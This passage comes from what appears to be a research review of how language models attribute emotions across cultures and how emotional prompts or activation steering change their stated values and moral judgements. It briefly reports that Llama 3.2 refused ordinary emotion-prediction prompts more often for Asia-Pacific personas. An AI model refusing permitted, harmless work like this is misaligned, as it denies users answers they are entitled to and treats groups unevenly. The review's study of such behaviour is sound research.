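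In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) tested whether models repeat stereotypes about nationalities. They had four models respond to 7,665 ISEAR events as people of 110 nationalities. Every persona received the same events, so any consistent difference came from the nationality in the prompt. The models assigned shame more often to personas from the Asia-Pacific region, and fear and joy more often to African ones.

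The models' explanations often relied on textbook ideas about a culture. For a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama 3.2 assigned shame to a Chinese persona and cited Confucian values. It assigned frustration to an Indian persona and added that such discussions would be common in India because of family expectations. It assigned anxiety to an American persona, and its explanation was only about the relationship. Llama 3.2 also refused to answer about 6% of prompts with Asia-Pacific personas, compared with 3% to 4% for other regions. For example, it refused to predict how a North Korean felt when a father came home after a long illness.

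The explanations read like stereotypes because they treat nationality as the reason for a person's feelings. The differences in frequency could still be accurate if people in some countries feel shame more often in these situations. ISEAR can't show whether they do, because its design gives each country about as many accounts of shame as of joy. It also provides human answers for only 16 of the 110 nationalities.

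For those 16 countries, Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared the models' answers with the writers' emotions. Accuracy for joy was at least 85% in every country, but accuracy for shame ranged from 20% in Australia and the United States to 65% in Malawi. Shame may be hard to identify in any culture, since the models in Turdubaeva and Lee's study often confused it with guilt, and many events, such as lying to a friend, could produce either.

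### The same questionnaire for people and models

A more direct comparison is to give people and models the same questionnaire. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used data from 598 European Americans and Latin Americans who had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. The European Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that assert a person's independence, such as pride and anger, while the Latin Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that connect people to one another, such as friendliness and guilt.

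Six models answered as people from the United States, Mexico and Chile. All six portrayed both cultures as expressing the connecting emotions more, so they were wrong about European Americans, a group that English text describes extensively. A large amount of training text about a group evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will portray its emotions accurately. The models' answers also varied far less than people's.

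As in the human study, the Latin American prompts were in Spanish. Bhattacharyya and colleagues then repeated them in English and counted how many of eight human findings each model reproduced, subtracting one for every finding it reversed. The average score rose from 2.3 to 4.7, and they take this as a sign that the models represent Latin American culture better in English. But results changed only for the three findings that compare Latin Americans with European Americans. When one group's prompts were in Spanish and the other's in English, any difference in how a model uses a rating scale in the two languages would look like a cultural difference. Using English for both removes that problem, so the improvement may have little to do with cultural knowledge.

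The results for negative emotions also need checking. A table in the paper lists anger as a connecting emotion and guilt as an independent one, the opposite of what the text says. This may only be a printing error, but if the analysis used the table's categories, those results would be unreliable.

Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey*, made a similar comparison with five older models. They looked for seven differences that psychologists had found between Japanese and American participants in situations that mix good and bad feelings. Four of the models reproduced three of the differences and reversed three others. The fifth, GPT-3.5, reproduced four and reversed two. Changing the prompt language affected the answers more than stating the participant's origin did. Language also had the larger effect in the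 CuLEmo results, though usually in the wrong direction.

### A shared map of emotions

The tests so far use only a model's answers. Researchers have also looked at the activations inside models, which are the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. If they average the activations for many angry sentences, they get a direction that represents anger in that model. They can then compare the direction u from one set of texts with the direction v from another using cosine similarity:

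cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, applied this to versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They found a direction for each emotion using neutral sentences rewritten to sound angry, sad, happy and so on. They compared these directions with ones from text by human authors, including English tweets, German plays, Hindi short stories and French articles for children. The average similarity was between 0.83 and 0.94 for texts in other languages, almost the same as for English. These figures would be easier to judge alongside the similarity between different emotions, such as anger in Hindi and fear in English.

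The match was less exact in the details. Some models distorted the distances between emotions, and one version of OLMo 2 distorted them severely in about half of its layers. A simple classifier that used the shared directions identified the emotion in non-English texts only 40% to 45% of the time, though this is better than chance.

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how Gemma 2 and Llama 3 represent emotion in English and Chinese. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of separate features, to find the features that responded to words associated with 26 emotions. They used the features common to both languages to predict people's ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. These shared features predicted the ratings about as well as the full set.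 Predictors trained on one language also worked on the other, but less accurately.

However, the shared features are not very specific to emotion. In one version of Gemma, about half of the roughly 16,000 features counted as part of the English emotion set, and nearly as many counted as part of the Chinese one. Wu and colleagues did show that a smaller selection of features could change the emotional tone of a model's writing.

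*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found nearly the same arrangement of 21 emotions in five small models. The reason for this similarity is unclear. One explanation the paper considers is that the arrangement comes from how human language, mostly English in these models' training data, describes feelings. The study has no data on models of other languages that could test this.

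A model can have this shared map and still know little about what causes each emotion in different cultures. Someone may know that black and white are opposites without knowing which of them mourners wear in China. In the same way, the map records how emotions relate to one another, for example that embarrassment is unpleasant and happiness is pleasant. To answer the question about kissing, a model also has to estimate

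P(emotion | event, culture)

which is the probability of each emotion given the event and the culture. A model that ignores the culture would give the same probabilities for Chinese and Arabic speakers. It might answer "happiness" for both, even if it represents happiness and embarrassment perfectly well in both languages.

Neither study that compared languages tests this second kind of knowledge. Reichman and colleagues used texts labeled with the emotion they express, and Wu and colleagues used ratings of single words. A text can express anger clearly in Hindi without showing whether the same event would have angered a German. A more direct test would be to describe the cheek kisses in Chinese and in Arabic, without emotion words, and check whether the model's activations are closer to embarrassment in Chinese and to happiness in Arabic.

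## What happens to a model's stated values and choices when an emotion is introduced?

A model may correctly identify the emotion an event is likely to cause and still give the same answers about values whether or not the prompt contains that emotion. Researchers test whether an emotion changes the answers by adding it to the prompt and comparing the results with the model's answers to neutral prompts. They take their theories and many of the stories they use from research on people, where some well-known effects of emotion on judgement have been hard to reproduce.

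### Emotions and judgement in people

*Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviews 35 years of research and distinguishes emotions by their source. An integral emotion comes from the decision itself, as when someone anxious about a risky investment chooses a safer one. An incidental emotion comes from something unrelated and carries over to the decision. For example, someone still angry about a parking ticket may be quicker to blame a colleague for a mistake. People are usually unaware of this carryover. In one study, people who were good at understanding emotions were less affected by incidental anxiety once they knew where it came from.

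Early studies mostly compared good moods with bad ones. In 1983, Johnson and Tversky had people read newspaper stories and then estimate how many deaths various dangers cause. Those who read distressing stories gave higher estimates, even for dangers unrelated to the stories.

Grouping emotions only by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant treats anger and fear alike. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner therefore proposed the appraisal tendency framework, which holds that an emotion inclines people to judge later events in the same way as the event that caused it. Fear comes from seeing a situation as uncertain and beyond one's control, so frightened people should be more pessimistic about other risks. Anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, so angry people should be more optimistic. *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) found both patterns, in people prone to these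 emotions and in people whom the experimenters had made afraid or angry. Angry people's estimates of risk were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

The framework also predicts which judgements an emotion should affect. Anger involves the thought that a person is responsible, while sadness involves the thought that circumstances are. In an earlier experiment by Keltner and colleagues, angry participants blamed individuals more for how things turned out, and sad participants blamed fate or the situation. Researchers should therefore look for an effect on judgements about the same matter as the emotion's appraisal, which in these two cases is responsibility.

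Later tests have given mixed results. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated the 2001 research with 780 Americans. It found the predicted links with optimism in general and with optimism about positive and ambiguous events, but not with optimism about negative events or with willingness to take risks. Hope, added because it is pleasant but uncertain, did not fit the framework either. *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024), a reviewer's summary in the editorial record, describes the emotions in this replication as dispositional. The results therefore concern people who tend to be angry or fearful, and do not show that making someone angry changes their judgement.

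Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), in *Incidentally elicited multiple, discrete emotions have differential effects on risky behavior*, used photographs to induce emotions. In their first study, 236 students saw the photographs and then pumped up a virtual balloon. They earned points for each pump but lost them if the balloon burst. Students in the fear and sadness groups took more risks than those in the anger and disgust groups, although the 2001 experiments had found fearful people more cautious than angry ones. The difference between the groups disappeared when the task was less uncertain.

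The evidence that emotions affect moral judgements is even weaker in one well-known case. In an experiment with 57 people, those who had drunk something bitter judged other people's behaviour more harshly, apparently because the taste disgusted them. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* repeated the experiment at several sites with 1,137 people and found little to no support for the effect.

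Results for emotions caused by the decision itself (integral emotions) may not apply to emotions caused by something unrelated (incidental emotions), or vice versa. *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions* (Ferrer and Ellis, 2021) combined eight experiments on how people perceive risk and what they intend to do about it, and reported early signs that the two kinds of emotion have different effects. Earlier results on risky choices were also contradictory and came from Western samples, as She, Eimontaite and colleagues (2017) noted in *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals*.

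A model therefore has no settled human pattern to match. If an unrelated story about disgust changes a model's moral judgements a lot, the effect may be stronger than it is in people.

### Ways of introducing an emotion to a model

Suppose a researcher wants to know how anger affects a model's answer to a dilemma about a woman whose parents want her to turn down a job abroad. The researcher can introduce the anger in three ways:

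- **Imagined emotion.** The prompt begins with an unrelated story, perhaps about a stolen bicycle, and asks the model to imagine being its angry owner. The dilemma follows.
- **Emotion in the story.** The dilemma itself says that the woman is angry.
- **Steering.** The prompt stays the same, but the researcher changes the numbers inside the model so that they move towards its representation of anger.

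The first method resembles an experiment on incidental emotion, but people who watch an upsetting film in such an experiment usually don't know that the researcher expects it to affect their next answer. Naming the emotion in a prompt and asking the model to answer in that state is more like giving an actor a part. If the answers change, the model may just be following instructions.

Writing the emotion into the story gives it to a character rather than to the judge, and this can change the facts of the case. A sensible judge may treat someone who refuses a request out of compassion differently from someone who refuses out of disgust, because their reasons differ.

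Steering leaves the wording unchanged, so the model gets no new instructions or facts. But it requires access to the model's internals, and the researcher must choose how strongly to steer.

### The gap between stated values and actions

People who say they care about the environment don't always recycle. Psychologists call this difference between stated values and chosen actions the value–action gap. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) introduces ValueActionLens, a test for this gap in language models.

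The test uses the 56 items of Schwartz's original survey in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work, religion or health. For each value and setting, a model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, making 14,784 actions in all. The tested model first states how much it agrees with the value, and in a second task chooses between the two actions. For example, when asked about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power as a value but chose the action that expressed it.

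Shen and colleagues summarise the results with an alignment rate. They reduce each answer to acceptance or rejection of the value and calculate an F1 score, here a measure of how far the rejections in the two tasks overlap:

F1 = 2B / (D₁ + D₂)

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of cases in which the model rejects the value in the first and second tasks, and B is the number in which it rejects the value in both. The score is 1 if the model rejects the value in the same cases each time and 0 if none of those cases overlap. Cases in which the model accepts the value both times do not affect the score.

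Overall scores ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, though the two answers conflicted in only 14% to 19% of cases. The scores look low because the models accepted most values, so even a modest number of conflicts was large compared with the number of rejections. Shen and colleagues point out that random answers would score only about 0.3 if 30% of them were rejections.

### An experiment with six emotions

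*Can Emotional Profiles Help Language Models Predict Value-Aligned Actions* (Önen, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, added emotions to this test. Önen used a model to write 616 English dilemmas, one for each combination of the 56 values and 11 topics. Five reviewers checked every dilemma and replaced any that at least one of them found faulty.

In the dilemma for equality and politics, the director of a training programme for future politicians must decide whom to admit. Candidates with a proven record have often had better connections, while those from disadvantaged backgrounds have had fewer chances to build a record. Three of the six possible actions uphold equality, from reserving a few places for disadvantaged candidates (+1) to admitting only disadvantaged candidates (+3). The other three go against it, from slightly preferring candidates with a record (−1)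 to admitting only candidates with a record (−3).

Önen introduced the emotions with 36 short stories, six each for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and trust. The anger, fear and sadness stories came from an existing collection for testing models. The joy and disgust stories came from ISEAR, the survey of remembered emotions, and the trust stories were new. Önen prompted the model to imagine being the main character, dwell on the emotion, and then answer while in that state. In the neutral condition, the model received no story.

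The experiment tested Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B in two tasks:

1. The model rates the value in the dilemma on a four-point scale. "Strongly agree" scores 2, "agree" 1, "disagree" −1 and "strongly disagree" −2.
2. The model sees the six actions and chooses the one that best fits the value. It receives the action's score, from −3 to +3.

Önen asked the first question in three versions and the second in five, to reduce the effect of wording and order. This came to 103,488 prompts across the three models.

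#### Measuring the gap

The main measure was the same alignment rate that Shen and colleagues used. The second was the alignment distance, which also takes strength into account. Önen put both scores on a scale from −1 to 1 and took the difference between them:

distance = |t₁ / 2 − t₂ / 3|

Here t₁ is the score for the stated value and t₂ is the score for the action, each averaged over the different versions of the question. If a model strongly agrees with equality, t₁ is 2/2 = 1. If it then chooses the mild action in favour of equality, t₂ is 1/3 ≈ 0.33. The distance between them is 0.67, although both answers support equality.

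Some of this distance comes from the scales. A model that simply agrees scores 0.5, but the nearest action scores 0.67, so the distance can't be zero for that single pair of answers. Only the strongest rating with the strongest action gives a perfect match. This is a good reason to rely more on the alignment rate, as Önen does.

The table shows the neutral results and how much each emotion changed them. A rise in the rate or a fall in the distance means that the two tasks matched better.

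| Condition | Llama, rate | Llama, distance | DeepSeek, rate | DeepSeek, distance | Qwen, rate | Qwen, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.271 | 0.421 | 0.217 | 0.368 | 0.263 | 0.453 |
| Anger | +0.164 | −0.009 | +0.059 | −0.028 | −0.080 | +0.061 |
| Disgust | +0.250 | −0.053 | +0.055 | −0.025 | +0.063 | −0.001 |
| Fear | +0.070 | −0.018 | +0.017 | −0.005 | −0.087 | +0.026 |
| Joy | +0.087 | +0.012 | +0.077 | +0.008 | −0.188 | +0.067 |
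| Sadness | +0.121 | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.015 | −0.104 | +0.027 |
| Trust | +0.162 | −0.012 | +0.084 | −0.015 | −0.141 | +0.053 |

All six emotions raised Llama's alignment rate. The thesis calls joy an exception in one place, but its own figures show that joy raised the rate by 0.087. Five emotions raised DeepSeek's rate, while five lowered Qwen's. Disgust was the only emotion that raised the rate in all three models, and its effect was four times as large in Llama as in Qwen.

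The emotions also affected different tasks in different models. In Llama, they mainly changed the choice of action, and every emotion made the chosen actions less forceful. In Qwen, they raised agreement with the values but left the actions largely unchanged. DeepSeek's answers changed slightly in both tasks.

#### How much of this is the value–action gap?

The neutral alignment rates (0.217, 0.263 and 0.271) are close to what chance would produce. Önen estimates that if a model's answers to the two tasks were unrelated, enough of its rejections would still coincide to give a rate of 0.17 to 0.26. So there was little measurable connection between stated values and actions for an emotion to strengthen or weaken.

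The alignment rate expected by chance also changes with the number of rejections. Suppose a model randomly rejects the value in 100 of the 616 dilemmas in each task. About 16 of the rejections will coincide, for an alignment rate of 0.16. If an emotion then makes the model agree more often, so that it rejects the value in only 20 dilemmas in the first task, about three rejections will coincide and the rate will fall to 0.05. The rate falls even though the answers were already unrelated and are no less consistent than before.

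This may have happened to Qwen, which agreed more with the values after reading an emotional story. Joy reduced its alignment rate from 0.263 to 0.075. Similarly, a model that rejects more values in both tasks can get a higher rate without becoming more consistent. Önen gives the share of rejections only as 12% to 20%, without saying how each emotion changed it, so the published figures can't rule out this explanation.

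Small changes in the rate also reflect only a few dilemmas. If a model rejects the value about 100 times in each task, a rise of 0.06 means that six more rejections coincide across the tasks. The table has no margins of error, so most of DeepSeek's changes are hard to tell apart from noise. Disgust's effect on Llama is large enough to distinguish from noise, since it would require about 25 more rejections to coincide.

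A more serious problem is that the second task has the model choose the action that best fits the value, rather than the action it would take itself. A model that rejects social power can therefore correctly choose the most domineering action, and the experiment counts this as a gap between its values and its actions.

Llama's results fit this explanation fairly well. In the neutral condition, some of the largest distances were for accepting one's portion in life (0.97), social power (0.89) and obedience (0.82). The smallest were for choosing one's own goals (0.01), social justice (0.02) and equality (0.06). This pattern would appear if Llama endorsed the second group but not the first, and always identified the matching action. The distance of 0.91 for a sense of belonging is harder to explain, because few models are likely to reject that value.

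The neutral condition is another weakness. The emotional prompts contained a story and an instruction to imagine being someone else, while the neutral prompt contained neither, so any difference between them could come from the emotion, the extra text or the role-play. Llama's actions became less forceful with all six emotions, as we would expect if any story had this effect. An unemotional story, such as one about someone doing the laundry, would have been a better comparison.

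Önen used an emotion questionnaire to check whether the stories produced the intended emotion in models' answers, and kept only those that worked in at least three of four models. Llama and DeepSeek were among the four, but Qwen, the model that responded differently in the main experiment, was not, so nobody had checked the stories on it.

#### Does the order of values change?

Emotions affected some values much more than others in Llama, the only model Önen examined in this detail. The distance for wealth fell with every emotion, by 0.26 to 0.42. The distance for respect for tradition rose by 0.37 with joy and 0.32 with trust. Joy and trust also increased the distances for loyalty and devoutness. These figures each come from only 11 dilemmas, and Önen treats them as exploratory.

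These figures measure how well two answers match, not which values became more important. The ratings from the first task could show whether an emotion raises neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle together and lowers the opposite ones, as his theory predicts, but the thesis reports only the average change across all values.

Önen also sees support for the appraisal tendency framework, because pleasant and unpleasant emotions did not have consistently opposite effects. But almost any irregular pattern would fit that description. The framework predicts specific effects on specific judgements, such as more blame after anger, which the experiment did not measure.

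The experiment is still good evidence that an emotional story can change a model's answers to unrelated questions, and that the changes differ between models. It is weak evidence that emotions affect how closely models' actions match their values.

### Emotions inside the story

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, wrote the emotion into the case itself. They took 4,678 situations from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing those on which people were likely to disagree. For each situation, GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion that suited it and wrote a version with each, adding a few words. In one example, the narrator buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. The positive version begins "Feeling joy" and the negative one "Feeling remorse".

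Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7. The table shows the average change from the original version.

The last two columns come from a second set of 1,008 situations, arranged in groups of four. The four claims in a group are almost identical, but two are reasonable and two are not. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. A reversal means adding an emotion changed which pair the model rated higher.

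| Model | Change, positive emotion | Change, negative emotion | Reversals, positive | Reversals, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

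Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions make models more lenient and negative ones make them stricter. Both effects appeared in four of the seven models. Negative emotions slightly raised the ratings that GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B gave, and positive ones slightly lowered those that Gemini 3 Flash gave.

The average effects were strongest in the two smallest models and weakest in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's ratings still changed in individual cases, but some rose and others fell, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average. The standard deviation of its changes after positive emotions was 1.09 points, slightly more than the 1.01 for Qwen-3-8B.

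Some of the exceptions make sense. Remorse is unpleasant, but it raised the ratings in most models, possibly because someone who feels remorse seems to know that they have done wrong. Relief often lowered the ratings, possibly because it suggests that the person expected to be caught. When these two emotions are excluded, the average changes were in the expected direction in all seven models, though Gemini's change for positive emotions was only 0.01.

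These exceptions also show why the experiment is hard to interpret. Saim and Jiang wanted to add an emotion without changing the action, but readers learn something about the narrator from their remorse. Some versions even gave the emotion as a motive, with phrases such as "out of compassion". A model that takes this information into account is not necessarily making a mistake.

#### The instructions and the reversals

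The instructions may have enlarged the effects. Saim and Jiang say the models rated each version independently, but the prompt presented all three versions together. It asked the models to compare the emotional versions with the original and consider how much the emotions changed the acceptability of the action. A model that follows instructions well will look for a difference. Rating each version in a separate conversation would show how much of the effect remains.

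The 20% reversal rate also needs a baseline. Ratings can change when a model answers the same question twice, particularly if the two pairs of claims started with similar scores. Without knowing how often reversals happen when no emotion is added, we can't tell how many the emotions caused.

A reversal is defined as any change in the sign of the difference between the two pairs. This includes improvements, where a model first rated the unreasonable claims higher and the emotion led it to rate the reasonable ones higher. By the published formula, a change from a clear difference to a tie would also count.

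#### Four human raters

To compare the models with people, Saim and Jiang asked four people to rate 100 of the forum situations in all three versions. The average rating was 3.82 for the original version, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four raters became more lenient after positive emotions and stricter after negative ones.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not share the models' pattern, but four raters are too few to show this. The fourth rater accounts for most of the rise after negative emotions, which shrinks from 0.25 to 0.04 without that person. Human raters also became more lenient after positive emotions, by 0.20 on average, more than GPT-5.1 did. Remorse made all four raters more lenient, as it did most of the models.

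The comparison suggests that people react less than the smaller models do. Qwen-3-8B's change of more than a point in both directions is far from any of the four raters' averages. But a larger group would have to rate the same versions, under the same instructions, before anyone could say how a model should respond.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Steering avoids the problem of added information because the prompt stays the same. Researchers take an emotion direction of the kind described in the previous section and add it to the activations while the model processes a new prompt:

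h′ = h + s · n · v

Here h is the original activation, v is the emotion's direction scaled to length 1, n is the typical length of an activation in that part of the model, and s is the strength the researcher chooses.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied this method to the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. To find a direction specific to each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average for all emotions.

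They then tested whether these directions affect the model's preferences. They listed 64 activities, ranging from helpful to harmful, and asked the model which it would prefer in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They used the answers to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

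The researchers then steered the model on half of the activities and left the rest unchanged. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

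Before steering the model, the researchers measured how active the directions for 35 emotions were when the model considered different activities. If a direction was naturally more active for the activities that the model preferred, adding it usually made an activity more popular with the model (r = 0.85). This is strong evidence that the directions influence the model's choices and don't merely correlate with them.

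The changes were large but did not reverse the model's priorities. The highest- and lowest-scoring of the three activities above were almost 1,900 points apart, so an average increase of 212 would still leave fraud far below formatting tables. The added direction was also strong, at half the length of a typical activation.

Sofroniew and colleagues added the emotion only where the model was processing the steered activities, which attached bliss or hostility to particular options. In human terms, this is closer to an integral emotion, which is a response to the option itself, than to a mood such as anger left over from a parking ticket. The model only stated its preferences and did not carry out any of the activities. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the results do not imply that the model feels anything.

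Steering also works in models other than Claude. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested nine open models with up to three billion parameters, and steering increased or decreased the target emotion's activity as intended in all of them. The size of the change ranged from 16 to more than 7,500 at similar steering strengths, mostly because the models' activations are arranged differently. Researchers therefore can't assume that the same strength represents the same amount of anger in two models.

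### A German voting questionnaire

Steering can also affect political answers. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues gave three small models the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that compares a voter's policy views with those of German parties (*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*).

Two of the models were of little use for the test because their answers hardly varied. Qwen-2.5-7B was fixed on one answer for 89% of the policy statements and Gemma-2-9B for 95%. Only Mistral-7B's answers varied enough to show an effect. Positive emotions moved its policy answers towards the left, and negative emotions moved them towards the right.

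However, the ranking of the parties that best matched Mistral's answers stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. The emotions did change some opinions, so a reader who looked only at the ranking would wrongly conclude that steering had no effect. Looking only at single policies could also mislead, because the changes might lead a reader to expect the model to support a different party.

Hollbeck and colleagues also steered Mistral along a direction that separates moral reasoning about duties from reasoning about consequences. This changed its answers to moral dilemmas in the way they had predicted, but didn't change its political answers. So one kind of judgement can change in a model while another stays the same.

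The evidence linking positive emotions to left-wing answers comes from one small model. The link could reflect how that model's training text connects emotions with politics, and a model with different training might show the opposite.

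## How could the emotion experiments be extended to several cultures?

Önen tested emotions only in English and warns that the results may not hold in other languages or cultures. Önen suggests adding cultural variation in later research, but the sentence is missing the words that say what might be "culturally stable or culturally contingent". The sentence before it is about how emotions interact with particular values, so Önen probably meant to ask whether an emotion affects the same values in every culture. For example, joy widened the gap between Llama's ratings and actions for respect for tradition, and a later experiment could test whether it also does so in Korean or for a user in Nigeria.

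Saim and Jiang describe the situations and list of emotions they used as English-centric, and expect that emotions may relate to moral judgement quite differently elsewhere. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), another study with English scenarios, also calls for tests in other languages. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have extended the emotion experiments in this way.

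*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports the closest experiment, which tested the effect of institutional failure rather than emotion. It compares moral judgements in nine languages on dilemmas that named an institution's failure outright, dilemmas that left the outcome uncertain, and personal dilemmas with no institution at stake. In Thai, the judgements were fairly permissive when the outcome was uncertain and much stricter when the failure was explicit, a reversal that no other language showed. The same change in a story can therefore have different effects in different languages. But one language in nine may stand out by chance, so the Thai result needs repeating.

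### Cultural personas without emotion

*Exploring the value-action gap* (Lakerveld, 2026), a companion thesis from the same Delft project, varied culture but not emotion. Lakerveld wrote twelve personas, each a list of ten attitudes from the World Values Survey, such as religiosity, trust and national pride. Lakerveld left out countries and life stories because models may give such details too much weight. Four personas were moderate, four were at the extremes of the cultural map, and four combined beliefs from opposite sides of it, such as believing in God and supporting abortion.

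The models rated a value in each of 616 dilemmas and then chose what they would do. This avoids a problem in Önen's experiment, where the task was to choose the action that best fits the value. The table shows the average distance between rating and action for two of the models, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.

| Persona | Qwen3.6 27B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.564 |
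| Moderate | 0.379 | 0.438 |
| Extreme | 0.491 | 0.546 |
| Mixed beliefs | 0.563 | 0.647 |

Moderate personas reduced the distance most, but this may only be because they made the model's answers milder. Suppose the six options on each scale are evenly spaced from −1 to 1. A model that strongly agrees with a value (1) and chooses the mildest action supporting it (0.2) has a distance of 0.8, although both answers favour the value. A model that somewhat agrees (0.2) and chooses the mildest action against the value (−0.2) has a distance of only 0.4, although its answers conflict. Qwen's alignment rate, which ignores how strong the answers are, fell slightly from 0.688 to 0.677 with moderate personas and rose to 0.803 with extreme ones.

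The weaker results for mixed beliefs matter more for cultural research, since many real people hold such combinations. In GPT-OSS, personas with mixed beliefs even increased the distance. Lakerveld also warns that models may just have matched words, because a persona's list could include "obedience" or "independence" when the dilemma was about the same thing. Lakerveld tried two formats for the personas and kept the one that reduced the gap more, which could make the benefit look larger than it is.

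Answering Önen's question requires an experiment that varies both emotion and persona, because an emotion might change a model's answers differently for each persona. The two theses tested emotions and personas separately, so their results can't be combined to show whether this happens.

### The difference between two effects

The rest of this section describes an illustrative design, which nobody has run. In its smallest version, it compares one emotion in two cultures, A and B. The quantity to measure is

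D = (emotion − neutral in culture A) − (emotion − neutral in culture B)

Each term is an average score, such as how strongly a model agrees with a value. D is zero if the emotion changes the score by the same amount in both cultures, even if one culture's scores are higher throughout.

For example, disgust raised Llama's alignment rate in English by 0.25, from 0.271 to 0.521. Suppose that in another language it raised the rate from 0.40 to 0.45 (these figures are invented). D would then be 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, meaning that disgust increased the alignment between Llama's ratings and actions more in English than in the other language. To find out whether disgust made any value more important, researchers should calculate D from the ratings of each value. If disgust raises agreement with obedience by the same amount in English and Hindi, for instance, that effect is stable across the two languages.

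*Effects of Suboptimally Presented Erotic Pictures on Moral Judgments* (Olivera-La Rosa, Corradi and colleagues, 2016) provides human data to illustrate the calculation. In the study, 112 students in Colombia and 112 in Spain rated harmful actions that serve a greater good, from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (perfectly OK). Before each rating, a picture flashed on the screen for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to report seeing it. The published averages imply that erotic pictures raised acceptance by 0.125 points in Colombia and 0.10 in Spain, compared with neutral pictures. D, the difference between these effects, is therefore only 0.025, although Colombians were 0.38 points more accepting overall.

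The abstract describes an interaction between culture and incidental factors, but the results section reports that the effect of the pictures did not differ significantly between the countries. A reader could easily mistake the overall difference between Colombians and Spaniards for a difference in how emotion affects them.

### Crossing language with country

The design should vary prompt language and country label separately. For Mexico, the model would receive prompts in English and in Spanish, each with and without a statement that the person lives in Mexico. Each of the four combinations needs an emotional and a neutral version, which makes eight conditions. The language and country parts of the design could follow *LLMs and Cultural Values*, which did not include emotion.

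A simpler method might be to use English throughout and ask the model to answer as a native speaker of Spanish. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tested this shortcut with eight models and 600 requests for advice from an online forum. The models answered either in one of 12 other languages or in English as a native speaker of that language. In a separate task, the models chose whether the user should confront the problem, withdraw, or redirect it, for example through mediation or compromise.

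| Recommended action | English, no persona | English, native-speaker persona | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Redirect | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |

The persona lowered the rate of confrontation by 1.8 points, while changing the language lowered it by 5.3. The gap between the two methods also varied between languages. A researcher who used Korean prompts for Korea but an English persona for Mexico could therefore mistake a difference in method for a cultural one. Won and Hu did not ask native speakers what they would advise, so the results can't show which method represents those speakers better.

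The label also has to fit the emotion story. Önen's prompts asked the model to imagine being the story's main character, so it would be clearer to say that the character lives in Mexico than that the user does. The neutral version then needs a character too, which is another reason to give it an unemotional story instead of no story.

### Stories that work in each language

The design should use both translated stories and new stories written by people from each culture. Translating an English story about a stolen bicycle into Hindi keeps the event the same, but the event may not cause the same emotion. A new story about anger by an Indian writer may produce the right emotion, but the event is different.

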